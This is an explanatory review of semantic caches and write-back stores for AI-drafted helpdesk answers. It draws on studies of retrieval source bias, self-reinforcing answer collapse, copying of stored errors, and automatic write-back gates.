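Training the verifier on borderline matches from the same kind of traffic made it beat the plain threshold in all 18 settings tested across three datasets. The largest gains were 6.9 points on chatbot prompts, 2.3 on searches and 0.9 on questions from the website Quora. Training still helped when up to about 30% of the labels were wrong, but on searches it took around 1,000 labelled examples to help. Using larger off-the-shelf verifiers hardly helped, and neither did requiring both questions to have the same verb. The verb rule separates "pause" from "cancel", but not "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio".

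Training can also make the verifier worse when the incoming messages change. In customer-support messages to Comcast, about 1% of borderline matches were reusable in the training period and 5% later. The verifier scored a good match above a bad one 86% of the time before training and 68% after. The same method improved the verifier on messages to Amazon, where the share of reusable matches stayed steady.

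Xin and Abouelseoud call their overall result a "weak Go". Xin sells a verification service based on these methods. Checking is worthwhile for a helpdesk if its staff can label perhaps a thousand borderline matches from the questions it receives and keep adding new ones. A small helpdesk is probably better off setting a high threshold for matches and letting the model draft more answers.

### What vCache guarantees

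vCache, the system that Schroeder and colleagues built, learns a separate threshold for each stored entry and lets the operator set a maximum error rate, δ (delta). For each new question, it estimates the probability p that the saved answer is correct, based on how that entry did with earlier questions of similar closeness. It then calls the model with a probability of at least

(1 − δ − p) / (1 − p)

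and otherwise serves the saved answer. Suppose the limit is 2% and p is 95%. The formula gives 0.03/0.05, so vCache calls the model 60% of the time. It serves the saved answer the other 40% of the time, and 5% of those answers are wrong, which makes 2% overall. If p is 98% or more, it can always serve the saved answer. Whenever it calls the model, it compares the new answer with the saved one and updates its estimate. It also uses a pessimistic value of p, to allow for having seen only a few questions.

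vCache's guarantee assumes that questions keep arriving at random from the same mix, and that p rises with similarity along an S-shaped curve. The guarantee held fairly well when Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) tested it in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, which proposes a rival system. vCache stayed within the limit in 14 of 15 tests, and in the other its error rate reached 1.4 times the limit. Fixed thresholds exceeded the limit in five or six tests, with error rates up to ten times the limit. Krites exceeded it in nine, even with a perfect judge, so those errors must have come from matches that passed the threshold without a check.

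vCache achieves this by being cautious. It doesn't reuse an entry until at least four later questions have tested it. At a 1% limit, between 33% and 64% of its decisions on three of the test streams involved an entry that had not reached that point. A helpdesk with many rare questions would get little reuse.

The bigger problem for a store of reviewed answers is that vCache counts a saved answer as correct when it matches what the model would write now. If the model repeats a mistake from its original draft, vCache will count the saved answer as wrong if the officer fixed the mistake and as right if she missed it. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) rebuilt vCache and ran it with five fairly weak models on hard questions. Between 62% and 92% of the reused answers were wrong, in line with the models' own error rates.

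The limit also applies to all requests, including those the model answers from scratch. On searches with a 1% limit, Cui and colleagues found that vCache answered only 3.5% of requests from the cache. It could have stayed within the limit even if 29% of those saved answers were wrong, although in practice its error rate is usually well below the limit. The guarantee also doesn't cover answers that have gone out of date, a risk that another system, FreshCache, is designed to control.

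vCache wouldn't help the part-time employee either. Her question doesn't mention her hours, so a model that sees only the question may well say 28 days too, and vCache would record a correct match.

### Checking whom the answer applies to

Her case requires information that isn't in the question. *ContextCache* (2025) deals with a similar problem in conversations, where "What are its key features?" needs a different answer after a question about databases than after one about cloud computing. It includes the earlier conversation when it looks for a match. For the holiday question, the system could look up the employee's hours in her staff record or ask her.

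Rathore and colleagues use similarity only as a first filter. Their system then checks that the two questions agree on details such as the measure, region and period, whether they ask for a figure or a comparison, and whether they ask about growth or decline. If any check fails, the system works out a new answer. They tested it on 200 questions, 146 of which needed a different answer from the saved one. All 146 passed the similarity filter, and the further checks stopped every one. The system reused the saved answer for 47 of the 54 questions where that answer was suitable. The checks took about 20 milliseconds. But the researchers built the test around the kinds of mismatch the checks were designed to stop, and real users will produce others. *FinCacheServe* (2026) takes a similar approach to financial documents, and also requires the version of the source filings to match.

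At the helpdesk, the officer could record that the 28-day answer applies to people who work five days a week. The system would then serve it only to employees whose hours match. The draft doesn't mention hours, so she would have to realise on her own that they matter. If she does, she should also put the condition in the answer itself: "If you work five days a week, you get 28 days." A part-time employee who receives that answer by mistake can then see that it isn't meant for her.

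## Why stored AI answers displace original sources

In July 2026, a father asks the benefits helpdesk whether he can take one day of unpaid parental leave for his disabled daughter's hospital appointment. The helpdesk's store contains both the GOV.UK guidance, which includes the exception for disabled children, and the answer approved in April 2025, which leaves it out. The stored answer covers the right kind of leave, so retrieving it isn't a false hit. The model can still answer correctly if it relies on the guidance.

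The retriever may rank the stored answer so far above the original guidance that the guidance never reaches the model. Even if both reach the model, it may draw mostly on the stored answer.

### How stored answers reach the top of the search results

A guidance page is written for all readers, so only a few of its sentences concern any one question. A stored answer matches its question more closely because it deals with that question alone and repeats many of its words. The match is closer still if the system compares new questions with stored questions, because people who want to know the same thing tend to word their questions similarly.

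*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) measured this advantage in an early write-back experiment. Five language models each answered 800 test questions, and the researchers added the answers to a collection of human-written documents. Retrievers that used embeddings alone then gave 65% to 86% of the top five places to the new answers. BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question, gave them 20% to 58%. BM25 doesn't learn from examples, so it can't have learned to favour an AI writing style. Its results suggest that an AI answer can rank highly just because it was written for that question.

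The researchers then repeatedly had the models answer from retrieved documents and added the answers to the collection. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. By then each question had about 50 AI answers, enough to fill the whole list, so volume also contributed to the decline. The human share still fell when the researchers introduced stronger models over successive rounds, dropping from 78% to 6% of BM25's top five results on one test set and from 87% to 19% on another.

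Style may give AI text a further advantage. Some retrievers rank AI-written text above human text with the same meaning, a tendency called *source bias* that *Perplexity Trap* (2025) credits Dai and colleagues with discovering. According to *Perplexity Trap*, the bias arises because AI text tends to have low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict each next word, and retrievers overrate such text.

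Later studies confirm the bias but dispute that all retrievers have it. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced it in four retrievers, all trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. Retrievers without this training showed no consistent bias. One of them, Contriever, ranked human text higher on both test sets before the training and AI text higher afterwards. Xion and Nejdl also found little support for the perplexity explanation.

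*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels tended to rank AI text above human text on all 14 datasets, although some of the differences could be chance. General-purpose embedding models varied: one favoured AI text on 13 datasets, while another favoured human text on 12. The researchers attribute the effect of relevance training to the passages people mark as relevant, which tend to be more fluent and more specific in their wording than the rest. AI text shares these features, so a retriever that learns to rank such passages higher will also rank AI text higher.

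An organisation can therefore reduce source bias by choosing its embedding model carefully, but an entry written for almost the same question a user asks will still have an advantage.

### Which passages the model relies on

Early evidence on how models handle competing passages looks contradictory. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models two passages for each question, one from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. Only one of the two supported the right answer. The models answered correctly 71% to 95% of the time when it was the AI-written passage, but only 15% to 22% of the time when it was the Wikipedia passage, even though they had answered all of those questions correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone.

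*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found much less of a problem. The study paired human passages with AI rewrites of them, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed little overall tendency to rely on their own rewrites. When the human passage was true and the model's own version was false, the models used the human passage in 67% to 81% of cases.

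The difference probably comes from how the AI passages were written. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, a model wrote each passage for the question being asked, and the bias was stronger when the passage more closely resembled the question. When Chen, Jin and colleagues tested passages written from a question and its answer, GPT-3.5 relied on them 86% of the time on one test set and 75% on the other, while Llama 2 relied on them only 38% and 57% of the time. A stored helpdesk answer is much more like these passages than like a rewritten web page, because it was also written for a question.

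A high search ranking can also help a stored answer at this step. GPT-3.5 relied on whichever passage came first 64% to 69% of the time. If a system lists passages in order of similarity to the question, a stored answer that resembles the question may be more likely both to be retrieved and to be used.

### When a model retrieves its own answers

Those experiments used older models, and each tested a single choice between two passages. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) used newer models and let the effect build up. They studied *self-authored references*, which are retrieved texts that the same model wrote from its own earlier answers.

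They began with 1,019 questions and the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for them. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from the pages in front of it. The model then expanded one or more of those answers into online articles, which became sources for the next round. There were three versions of the simulation:

- *Replace All* swapped every source for a new article in each round, for 10 rounds.
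- *Replace One* swapped one original page for an article in each round, for 20 rounds.
- *Search* kept all the original pages, added one article per round for 30 rounds, and retrieved the ten best-matching passages each time.

For questions that asked for a comparison, such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?", Druck and Smith counted a simulation as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same items. For questions that asked for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding, they counted it as collapsed when another model judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases of each other.

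Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. The table gives the share of questions that had collapsed at the start and end of the simulations with GPT-5.2 Chat:

| Simulation | Comparisons, start | Comparisons, end | Advice, start | Advice, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Search | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

Search is the closest to write-back because the original pages stay in the store and compete for places. In a larger run of Search with GPT-5.2, 74% of 742 comparison questions and 83% of 102 advice questions collapsed. Druck and Smith tested Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only in Replace One, where 69% to 98% of questions collapsed.

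In a control without references the AI had written itself, the answers varied only as much as random sampling would predict, so repeated questioning alone doesn't cause the collapse. AI-written text in general doesn't seem to be enough either. An AI detector classed about 40% of the original pages for the comparison questions as AI-written, yet few of those questions had collapsed at the start.

A single article had a surprisingly large effect. After one round of Replace One, 23% of comparison questions had collapsed, even though 80% to 90% of the sources were still original pages. This compares with 29% after one round of Replace All, when every source was self-authored.

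The models' citations help to explain this. At that stage of Replace One, self-authored references had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for original pages that the detector classed as AI-written and 7.4% for human-written ones. Quality appears to explain only part of this gap. GPT-5.2 scored the new articles higher for directness, relevance and organisation, and about the same for accuracy. But when Druck and Smith compared only sources with full marks for directness, relevance and organisation, the self-authored ones still had a citation rate of 38.2%, against 13.3% for the originals. In a regression that controlled for eight quality scores, self-authorship added about 26 percentage points to the citation rate, and AI authorship by itself added nothing.

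The researchers suspect that models favour their own writing, but they couldn't tell whether style or content was responsible. Content could matter a lot, because an article based on an answer that already combined the other pages can support most of the next answer by itself. The quality scores may not fully capture this. The researchers also didn't test whether a model cites another model's articles just as often, so it isn't clear that switching to a new model would help.

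The results for individual items matter most to a helpdesk. In one simulation, the model's first ten answers about the best video games all mentioned *Half-Life*, but none of its last ten did. Across the comparison questions, items that appeared in only a few of the first answers usually disappeared, as did about 7% to 10% of those that had appeared in all of them. When Druck and Smith ran a question about Twitch streamers nine times, different names remained each time.

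Policy answers could lose conditions and exceptions in the same way. Suppose the model, working from the guidance, would mention the exception for disabled children in six out of ten drafts about parental leave, but the officer happens to approve one of the other four. If later drafts rely on that stored answer, most of them may omit the exception.

That is an extrapolation, because Druck and Smith left out purely factual questions. When a question has one right answer, identical answers are desirable. The study measured lost variety, not lost accuracy, so the 79.6% is not an error rate. Human review of the articles and new outside pages in the store, both absent from the study, could make collapse less likely in practice.

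### Why stable accuracy can be misleading

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, did measure accuracy. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and found ten web pages for each through Google. Then a small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote 20 articles per question, each combining some of those pages. The researchers added the articles one at a time and tracked three rates:

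- The *pool contamination rate* is the share of all available documents that are AI-written.
- The *exposure contamination rate* is the AI-written share of the top ten search results.
- The *citation contamination rate* is the AI-written share of the documents that the answering model cites.

"Contamination" here means only that AI wrote the document, whether or not it is correct. The researchers ran the test with BM25 and with a language model as the ranker:

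| AI share of pool | BM25: top ten | BM25: citations | BM25: accuracy | Model: top ten | Model: citations | Model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 56% | 69% | 45% | 53% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 69% | 76% | 79% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 87% | 68% | 80% | 82% | 70% |

With BM25, both selection steps increased the share of AI articles, from 33% of the pool to 43% of the top results and then 56% of the citations. By the end, the ten original pages could have filled all ten top places, but on average they held two. Some of this happened because the article writer was instructed to include distinctive keywords from the original pages so that searches would find the articles. Helpdesk drafts aren't written with that instruction.

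Answer accuracy hardly changed, because the AI articles were correct more often than the web pages (66.8% versus 51.7%, according to an AI judge). An article that draws on several pages can be better than most of them, so someone who wants only the most accurate answer today might reasonably choose the articles.

The system loses independent evidence. Suppose three documents each have a 10% chance of being wrong about the same point. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. If two of them repeat the third, the chance is 1 in 10. Three agreeing documents look the same in both cases, so a model or reviewer that counts agreeing sources can be far too confident.

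Average accuracy can also stay level while mistakes become harder to correct, so tracking it alone can miss the problem. In the experiment by Chen, He and colleagues, the models' accuracy was roughly stable over ten rounds, but the share of questions with a correct document in the top five search results fell by about 20%. The loss came from questions the models were already getting wrong. By the tenth round, the top results for those questions almost never included the right answer, and few questions changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

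The articles in Yu and colleagues' main test always came directly from original web pages, never from earlier AI articles. The stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence about a store where each draft may build on the last one.

Yu and colleagues also tested deliberately misleading articles. These took up 14% to 24% of the top ten places with BM25 but less than 0.1% with the language-model ranker. The answering model almost never cited them, though accuracy with BM25 fell from 68% to 66%. The language-model ranker and the answering model may be less likely to screen out an approved answer that is right on every point it covers but leaves out one exception, because such an answer is more like the articles in the main test, which both rankers placed near the top.

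### How a company's store differs from the web

The argument that AI articles were more accurate than the original pages applies poorly to a helpdesk. The average web page is a weak standard, and a stored answer about parental leave is unlikely to be more reliable than the official guidance it came from.

A company also has more control over its store. It can record which entries came from a model, whereas a web search engine has to estimate this, and people review the entries. Many staff questions have one right answer, so a loss of variety often does no harm in itself.

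In other ways the problem could be worse at a helpdesk. A model's articles on the web compete with pages by many authors, but one model may have drafted every answer in a helpdesk's store, and a single section of guidance may be the only original source on a point. If the store contains ten approved answers about parental leave and the retriever passes on five passages, it can easily leave that section out. Merging duplicate entries would help, since Search and similar simulations depend on new versions of the same answer accumulating.

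The effect of human editing is less clear. When an officer rewrites a draft, it becomes less like the model's own text, which may reduce any bias towards familiar style, but it will still resemble the question.

### Keeping original sources in use

One remedy is to rank documents by type of source as well as by similarity. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity score by a weight for its source type. On 120 health documents, this raised the share of suitable documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. The test was small, and the method works only if the system knows each document's source type.

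Suppose the helpdesk gives official guidance a weight of 1 and stored answers a weight of 0.8. A stored answer with a similarity of 0.92 then scores about 0.74, and a guidance section with a similarity of 0.78 ranks above it. But if the new question is almost the same as the old one, the stored answer's similarity might be 0.98, giving it a score of 0.784 and ranking it just above the guidance. A weight of 0.7 would prevent that, but it would also put loosely related guidance above useful stored answers. The helpdesk would have to tune the weights on its own questions.

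Weights affect only which passages reach the model. The system can also influence how the model uses those passages by labelling each one with its author. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that such labels changed citation quality by 3% to 18%, and that three models favoured documents labelled as human-written, even when the label was false. In one test, the relevant documents were AI-written and the irrelevant ones were human-written. Llama 3 had 45% of its citations correct with true labels and 57% with the labels swapped.

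Labels could therefore help the GOV.UK page compete with stored answers. But if the helpdesk labels a lightly edited AI draft "written by a benefits officer", the model may give the draft too much weight. The provenance record could supply a more precise label.

Reserving a quota of the retrieved passages for original sources would guarantee the exception for disabled children a chance of reaching the model, but the model might still not use it. Many answers collapsed in the early rounds of Replace One even though original pages held at least 80% of the places, more than most quotas would reserve.

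Research on adding variety to search results is also mixed. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) notes that some systems gain several points on questions that need facts from more than one document, but controlled comparisons find no significant improvement. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports that models often underuse varied passages when answering open-ended questions, and that prompts meant to fix this often make the answers worse.

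Splitting stored answers into smaller passages may help a little. Druck and Smith found in preliminary tests that larger passages led to faster collapse, perhaps because a large passage can contain a complete answer. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* also found that models relied less on AI-written passages that stopped partway through. However, splitting an answer can separate a rule from its exception, which is the mistake the helpdesk is trying to avoid. It makes more sense to keep sections of the guidance whole, so that they are as complete as the stored answers.

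If the embedding model favours AI style, the operator can correct this bias without retraining the model. Huang and colleagues estimated how embeddings of AI text differ from those of human text with the same meaning, then removed that difference from every passage's embedding. This cut the measured bias by 33% to 90%, depending on the retriever. The correction does not address a stored answer's resemblance to the question.

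The strictest option is to keep stored answers out of the model's sources. The system could still search them, then use the best match's provenance record to find the original documents and give only those to the model. For the father's question, the April 2025 entry would lead to the current GOV.UK page, and the old wording would not reach the model. None of these studies tested this design. It would take more work than sending a saved answer, and it would lose any improvements the officer had made to the draft unless someone had added them to an original source such as the staff handbook.

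## How a stored error is copied into new answers

A mistake can get worse as it passes from one answer to the next. Suppose the GOV.UK guidance doesn't reach the model when the father asks for one day off for his disabled daughter's hospital appointment:

1. The retriever finds the April 2025 entry, with its rule about whole weeks and no exception for disabled children.
2. The model follows the entry and drafts a reply: "No, you have to take a full week, even for a single appointment."
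3. A second officer compares the draft with the stored entry, sees that they agree and approves it.
4. The system stores the reply under the father's question.
5. Another parent of a disabled child asks about a single day off, and the new entry is now the closest match.

The first entry was incomplete, but the second answers a direct question incorrectly. Its stored question mentions a disabled child, so it will rank highest for the parents it misleads. Deleting the first entry would no longer protect them.

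The *copying rate* (a) measures how often step 2 goes wrong. It is the added chance that a new draft is wrong when the stored entry it draws on is wrong:

a = (share of drafts that are wrong when the entry is wrong) − (share that are wrong when the entry is right)

The second term is there because models also make mistakes when they work from correct entries.

### How often models copy a wrong entry

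Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring this rate directly in *MemDoctor*. They studied an AI assistant that stores records of long conversations, including images, and answers questions from them. For questions the assistant had answered correctly, they planted an error in the records it needed. Some errors replaced a fact with a plausible wrong value, and others removed the fact. For comparison, they made a harmless edit to the same records, usually by reordering the sentences.

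| Planted error | Right answer still available elsewhere? | Wrong answers after the error | Wrong answers after the harmless edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | No | 71% | 3% | 68 points |
| Wrong value | Yes | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| Missing fact | No | 61% | 2% | 59 points |
| Missing fact | Yes | 9% | 4% | 5 points |

In the experiment, a second source that supported the right answer made a large difference, so it matters a lot whether stored answers displace the original guidance in the search results. If the father's question brings up both the old entry and the GOV.UK section, the model has a good chance of answering correctly. A second stored answer with the same omission wouldn't help, because it wouldn't support the right answer.

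These rates apply to errors on the point the user asks about, because Jiang and colleagues kept an edit only if the assistant could no longer answer correctly from the edited records alone. A wrong notice period in a stored answer would do little harm to someone asking about the age limit.

When a wrong value was planted in a stored record, 97% of the wrong answers quoted that record as evidence. Asking the model to cite its sources gives little protection, because an officer who follows the citation will find a stored entry that supports the draft.

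Copying also depends on how well the model learned the fact in training. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models use a store of records to answer questions about 36 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and then added the answers to the store. When every retrieved record was false, the models had a 71% probability of copying the error for the third of facts they had learned least well and 41% for the third they had learned best. A helpdesk model is therefore most likely to repeat wrong entries about the employer's own policies, which its training probably didn't cover. The probability of copying also rose with the number of false records retrieved, so a wrong answer is more likely to be repeated if the store holds duplicates of it.

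### Close matches and the quality of the store

Xiong and colleagues studied copying over thousands of tasks in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They ran three agents, mostly with the model GPT-4o-mini:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions from electronic health records.
- AgentDriver plans a car's route over the next three seconds.
- CIC-IoT Agent identifies types of attack on a network of connected devices.

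Each agent retrieved one to four past records as examples for a new task. The more the new task resembled the stored ones, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this *experience-following*. It helps when the stored output is good, but a bad stored output makes the new one worse.

They then compared four ways of running the store. A fixed store never grew. A second store kept every new record. A third used an automatic filter, and a fourth used a strict filter that admitted only correct results. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed correctly:

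| Store | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything stored | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Automatic filter | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict filter | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, though the difference was slight for CIC-IoT Agent. The automatic filter nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy, but AgentDriver still performed worse with the filter than with its fixed store.

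AgentDriver's automatic and strict filters admitted similar numbers of new records (981 and 998), so the automatic filter did worse because of which records it admitted. AgentDriver succeeded on only about 740 of 2,000 tasks with the automatic filter, so at least 240 of the 981 new records, or 24%, must have been failures. Adding the new records to the 180 correct routes in the fixed store did more harm than good. The automatic filter was a language model with fairly lenient instructions to accept a route that generally moved towards the goal, stayed on the road and avoided collisions.

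EHRAgent's automatic filter relied on the agent's own signal that it had finished the task, and admitted 1,781 new records. The agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of those records were wrong. Accuracy still rose by 14 points, probably because the records contained code, and code that produces a wrong answer can still show the agent how to search the database. A wrong answer about parental leave is much less useful as an example, so a helpdesk shouldn't expect to gain from a store in which most entries are wrong.

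Experience-following is a correlation between running averages, and both averages could rise as the store grows even if the agent copies nothing. The researchers therefore ran a more direct test on AgentDriver, giving the agent the same retrieved examples but with correct routes in place of the stored ones. The agent performed better with the correct routes from the start, so errors in the stored routes were lowering its performance. The gap widened over time when the agent stored everything or used the automatic filter. With the strict filter, the gap gradually closed, and by about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the corrected ones.

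Xiong and colleagues call the strict filter "human evaluation", but they simulated the reviewer by comparing each result with the known right answer. This simulated reviewer caught every error, while human reviewers in most of the experiments on planted errors caught well under half. The 38.9% and 50.9% therefore show what a perfect reviewer could achieve. The study didn't test a reviewer who misses some errors, as helpdesk reviewers do.

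### Deleting entries that lead to bad results

The same study tested two ways of deleting records. The first removed records that the agent had rarely used recently. This shrank EHRAgent's automatically filtered store from 1,881 records to 379, and accuracy fell by only one point.

The second method looked at results. Once the agent had retrieved a record about five times, the system averaged the scores of the tasks that had used it and deleted the record if the average was poor. The scores came from the same filter that had admitted the records:

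| Filter | Deletion by results | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | No | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Automatic | Yes | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Strict | No | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Strict | Yes | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Deletion based on perfect scores helped all three agents. Since the strict filter had kept wrong records out, most of the gain probably came from removing correct records that made poor examples. Deletion based on the automatic filter's scores lowered CIC-IoT Agent's performance by more than seven points. The filter's mistakes had first let in bad records and then led to the removal of good ones, and both did damage.

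A helpdesk that deletes entries based on an AI judge's scores or users' clicks runs the same risk, since the father may well click "Helpful" under the wrong answer. Deleting entries according to how later answers turned out works only if someone checks whether those answers were right.

### Errors that return in new summaries

Many systems also condense old records into rules or summaries, which are shorter and easier to reuse. A helpdesk might have a model read 50 past replies about parental leave and write a one-page guide. If the guide includes a false rule that every parent must take leave in whole weeks, new replies will follow it. An officer may later notice the mistake and delete the guide, but the replies that followed it remain, and the model can copy the rule from them into the next guide.

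Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They propose a remedy, *Anti-Persistence*, in which the agent keeps records of what it did and whether it succeeded, but not the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the agent can use similar records directly or write fresh guidance from them, which it discards after the task.

They tested four memory designs with three open-weight models on household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments, all simulated in text. After ten rounds of learning, the average success rates on unseen tasks were:

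| What the agent keeps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rules and summaries only | 49.0% |
| Records, rules and summaries | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records only, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |

Adding rules and summaries to the records made the average worse. Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine combinations of model and task type. With the model Gemma 4, it scored lower than joint storage of records and rules on science tasks (54.1% against 56.3%). It also scored slightly lower on household tasks (97.3% against 98.0%) than Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes notes on its own failures. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

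A more direct comparison ran the same method with the guidance either stored or discarded. Discarding it helped in all four settings. On household tasks, success rose from 26.7% to 54.7% for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 3 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

These results support throwing summaries away, but they don't prove that stored errors were producing new ones, because stored guidance could also do harm by not suiting the next task. To test this directly, Wang and colleagues traced each new rule to its "parents", the stored rules the agent was using when it created the records behind the new rule. They flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points.

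This is weak evidence of inheritance. Hard tasks may retrieve the same few rules repeatedly, which would make both parent and child look bad. The paper doesn't report how many rules were in each group, and its totals hadn't been checked against the underlying logs. It also states that the analysis can't show cause.

Two smaller experiments tested the content of the rules. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without any rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The agent thus completed about one task fewer with wrong rules than with none, a difference that could easily be chance. In the other experiment, GPT-5.5 vetted each new rule before the agent stored it. This raised success on shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0% for the agent that kept only rules. But adding the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0%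 to 44.0%, so vetting a rule evidently doesn't ensure that it will help with the next task.

A model can repeat an error when it rewrites a summary, even after it has seen the correct information. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that updated a running summary after each action. The summary placed the agent in a bathroom and said that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its next summary corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot. A later summary named the bathroom again, and the claim about the pot eventually disappeared without being corrected. The researchers selected this single run of a small model afterwards, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how often.

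Summaries can also leave out warnings. According to *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), summarizing a conversation into stored notes can turn a tentative claim into a flat statement, which later steps then treat as established. A single wrong note spread through the whole chain of steps with all five models tested. If an officer writes "I think this has to be a whole week, but check with HR", the summary may keep only "this has to be a whole week".

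Anti-Persistence doesn't apply directly to a helpdesk. Wang's agents recorded whether each task had succeeded, but a helpdesk's past replies usually don't include that information. Writing a new guide from those replies would repeat the old mistake each time. The helpdesk would do better to write any guide from the official guidance and the staff handbook, and to use old replies only to find out what people ask.

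### What automatic gates check

A *write-back gate* is an automatic check that decides whether to add a new answer to the store. Chinthala's *Bidirectional RAG* combines three:

- *Grounding*: do the retrieved passages support the draft?
- *Attribution*: do the draft's citations refer to passages that the system actually retrieved?
- *Novelty*: is the draft different enough from everything already in the store?

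For the grounding check, a small model estimates the probability that each passage supports each sentence of the draft. The system takes the highest probability for each sentence, and the draft passes the check if the average of these is at least 0.65.

The system stored 140 answers on average with the gate and 500 without it. The share of questions with a close enough match in the store rose from 20% to 41%, but the citation score fell from 58% without write-back to 33% with the gate. The gate prevented less than half of the decline seen when the system stored everything.

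On three of the four question sets, the original documents provided no close matches, so every close match after write-back must have been one of the system's own answers. Chinthala didn't measure whether the final answers were correct, and used only 500 questions per set, too few to show what happens to a store over months of use.

Lu and colleagues used a stricter gate in *WRITEBACK-RAG*, where the training questions had known answers. The system first keeps only questions that the model answers better with retrieved passages than without them. It then looks for passages that improve the answer on their own, and a model condenses these into a note. If no passage qualifies, the system uses the two highest-ranked passages instead. It needed this fallback for 96% of the selected questions in one of the six test sets.

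Both checks apply to the questions and source passages, not to the finished notes, so a made-up detail can still enter the store. But the system wrote all its notes from Wikipedia in a single pass, so no note became a source for another. The average gain of 2.14 points is evidence that condensing original sources can help, but not much evidence of what happens when a store reuses its own answers for years. The researchers also kept the notes in a separate index, which would suit a helpdesk too because an operator can remove all the notes without touching the original documents.

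### How a wrong entry can support its own copy

A gate that compares a draft only with retrieved text has a serious gap once the retrieved text includes stored answers. Suppose the draft reply to the father has four sentences. Three are correct, and the fourth says that he has to take a full week. The system has retrieved both the GOV.UK section, which contradicts that sentence, and the April 2025 entry, which supports it. The grounding check might give these probabilities:

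| Sentence | Support from GOV.UK | Support from stored entry | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct sentences | 0.95 each | 0.95 each | 0.95 each |
| "You have to take a full week" | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The average score is 0.94, so the draft passes easily. The check uses only the highest score for each sentence, so the repeated error gets its score from the wrong entry, and the contradiction in the official guidance has no effect.

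To catch the false sentence, this gate would have to exclude stored answers from the comparison and require every sentence to pass. If it only excluded stored answers, the false sentence would score 0.02, but the average would still be 0.72, above the threshold.

The novelty check rejects a draft whose similarity to an existing entry is above 0.90, so it could keep a correction out. A corrected answer that differs from the old one in a single condition would probably score above the threshold. A loosely reworded copy of the mistake might score below it and be stored.

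Gates that select for agreement can also reinforce errors. Chen and colleagues tested one that admitted only consistent answers. When most of the store was already false, the gate favored false answers, and the store ended up about 99% false with every model. In *MemDoctor*, the assistant checked its own answers against its memory without knowing which were wrong. It found no problem in two thirds of the cases with a planted wrong value. Jiang and colleagues point out that a wrong value will pass any check against memory if every record repeats it.

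One of their examples shows that a separate check and a return to the original conversation can help. The original conversation said that a warehouse near an airport can cut delivery times by 20–40%, but the researchers had changed the stored record to "by a significant amount". When asked how large the reduction was, the assistant answered "a significant amount", and its first review concluded that the record supported this. A separate check found that the record contained no figure, so the system went back to the original conversation and recovered the 20–40%.

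### Why a stronger grader may not be enough

Some systems have a model grade each answer and save the grade with the entry. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports that such grades tend to be too high for wrong entries. A system that ranks entries by grade will therefore retrieve the most overrated mistakes more often. Even if the system ranks by similarity alone, a high grade can do harm when the model sees it and trusts the entry more.

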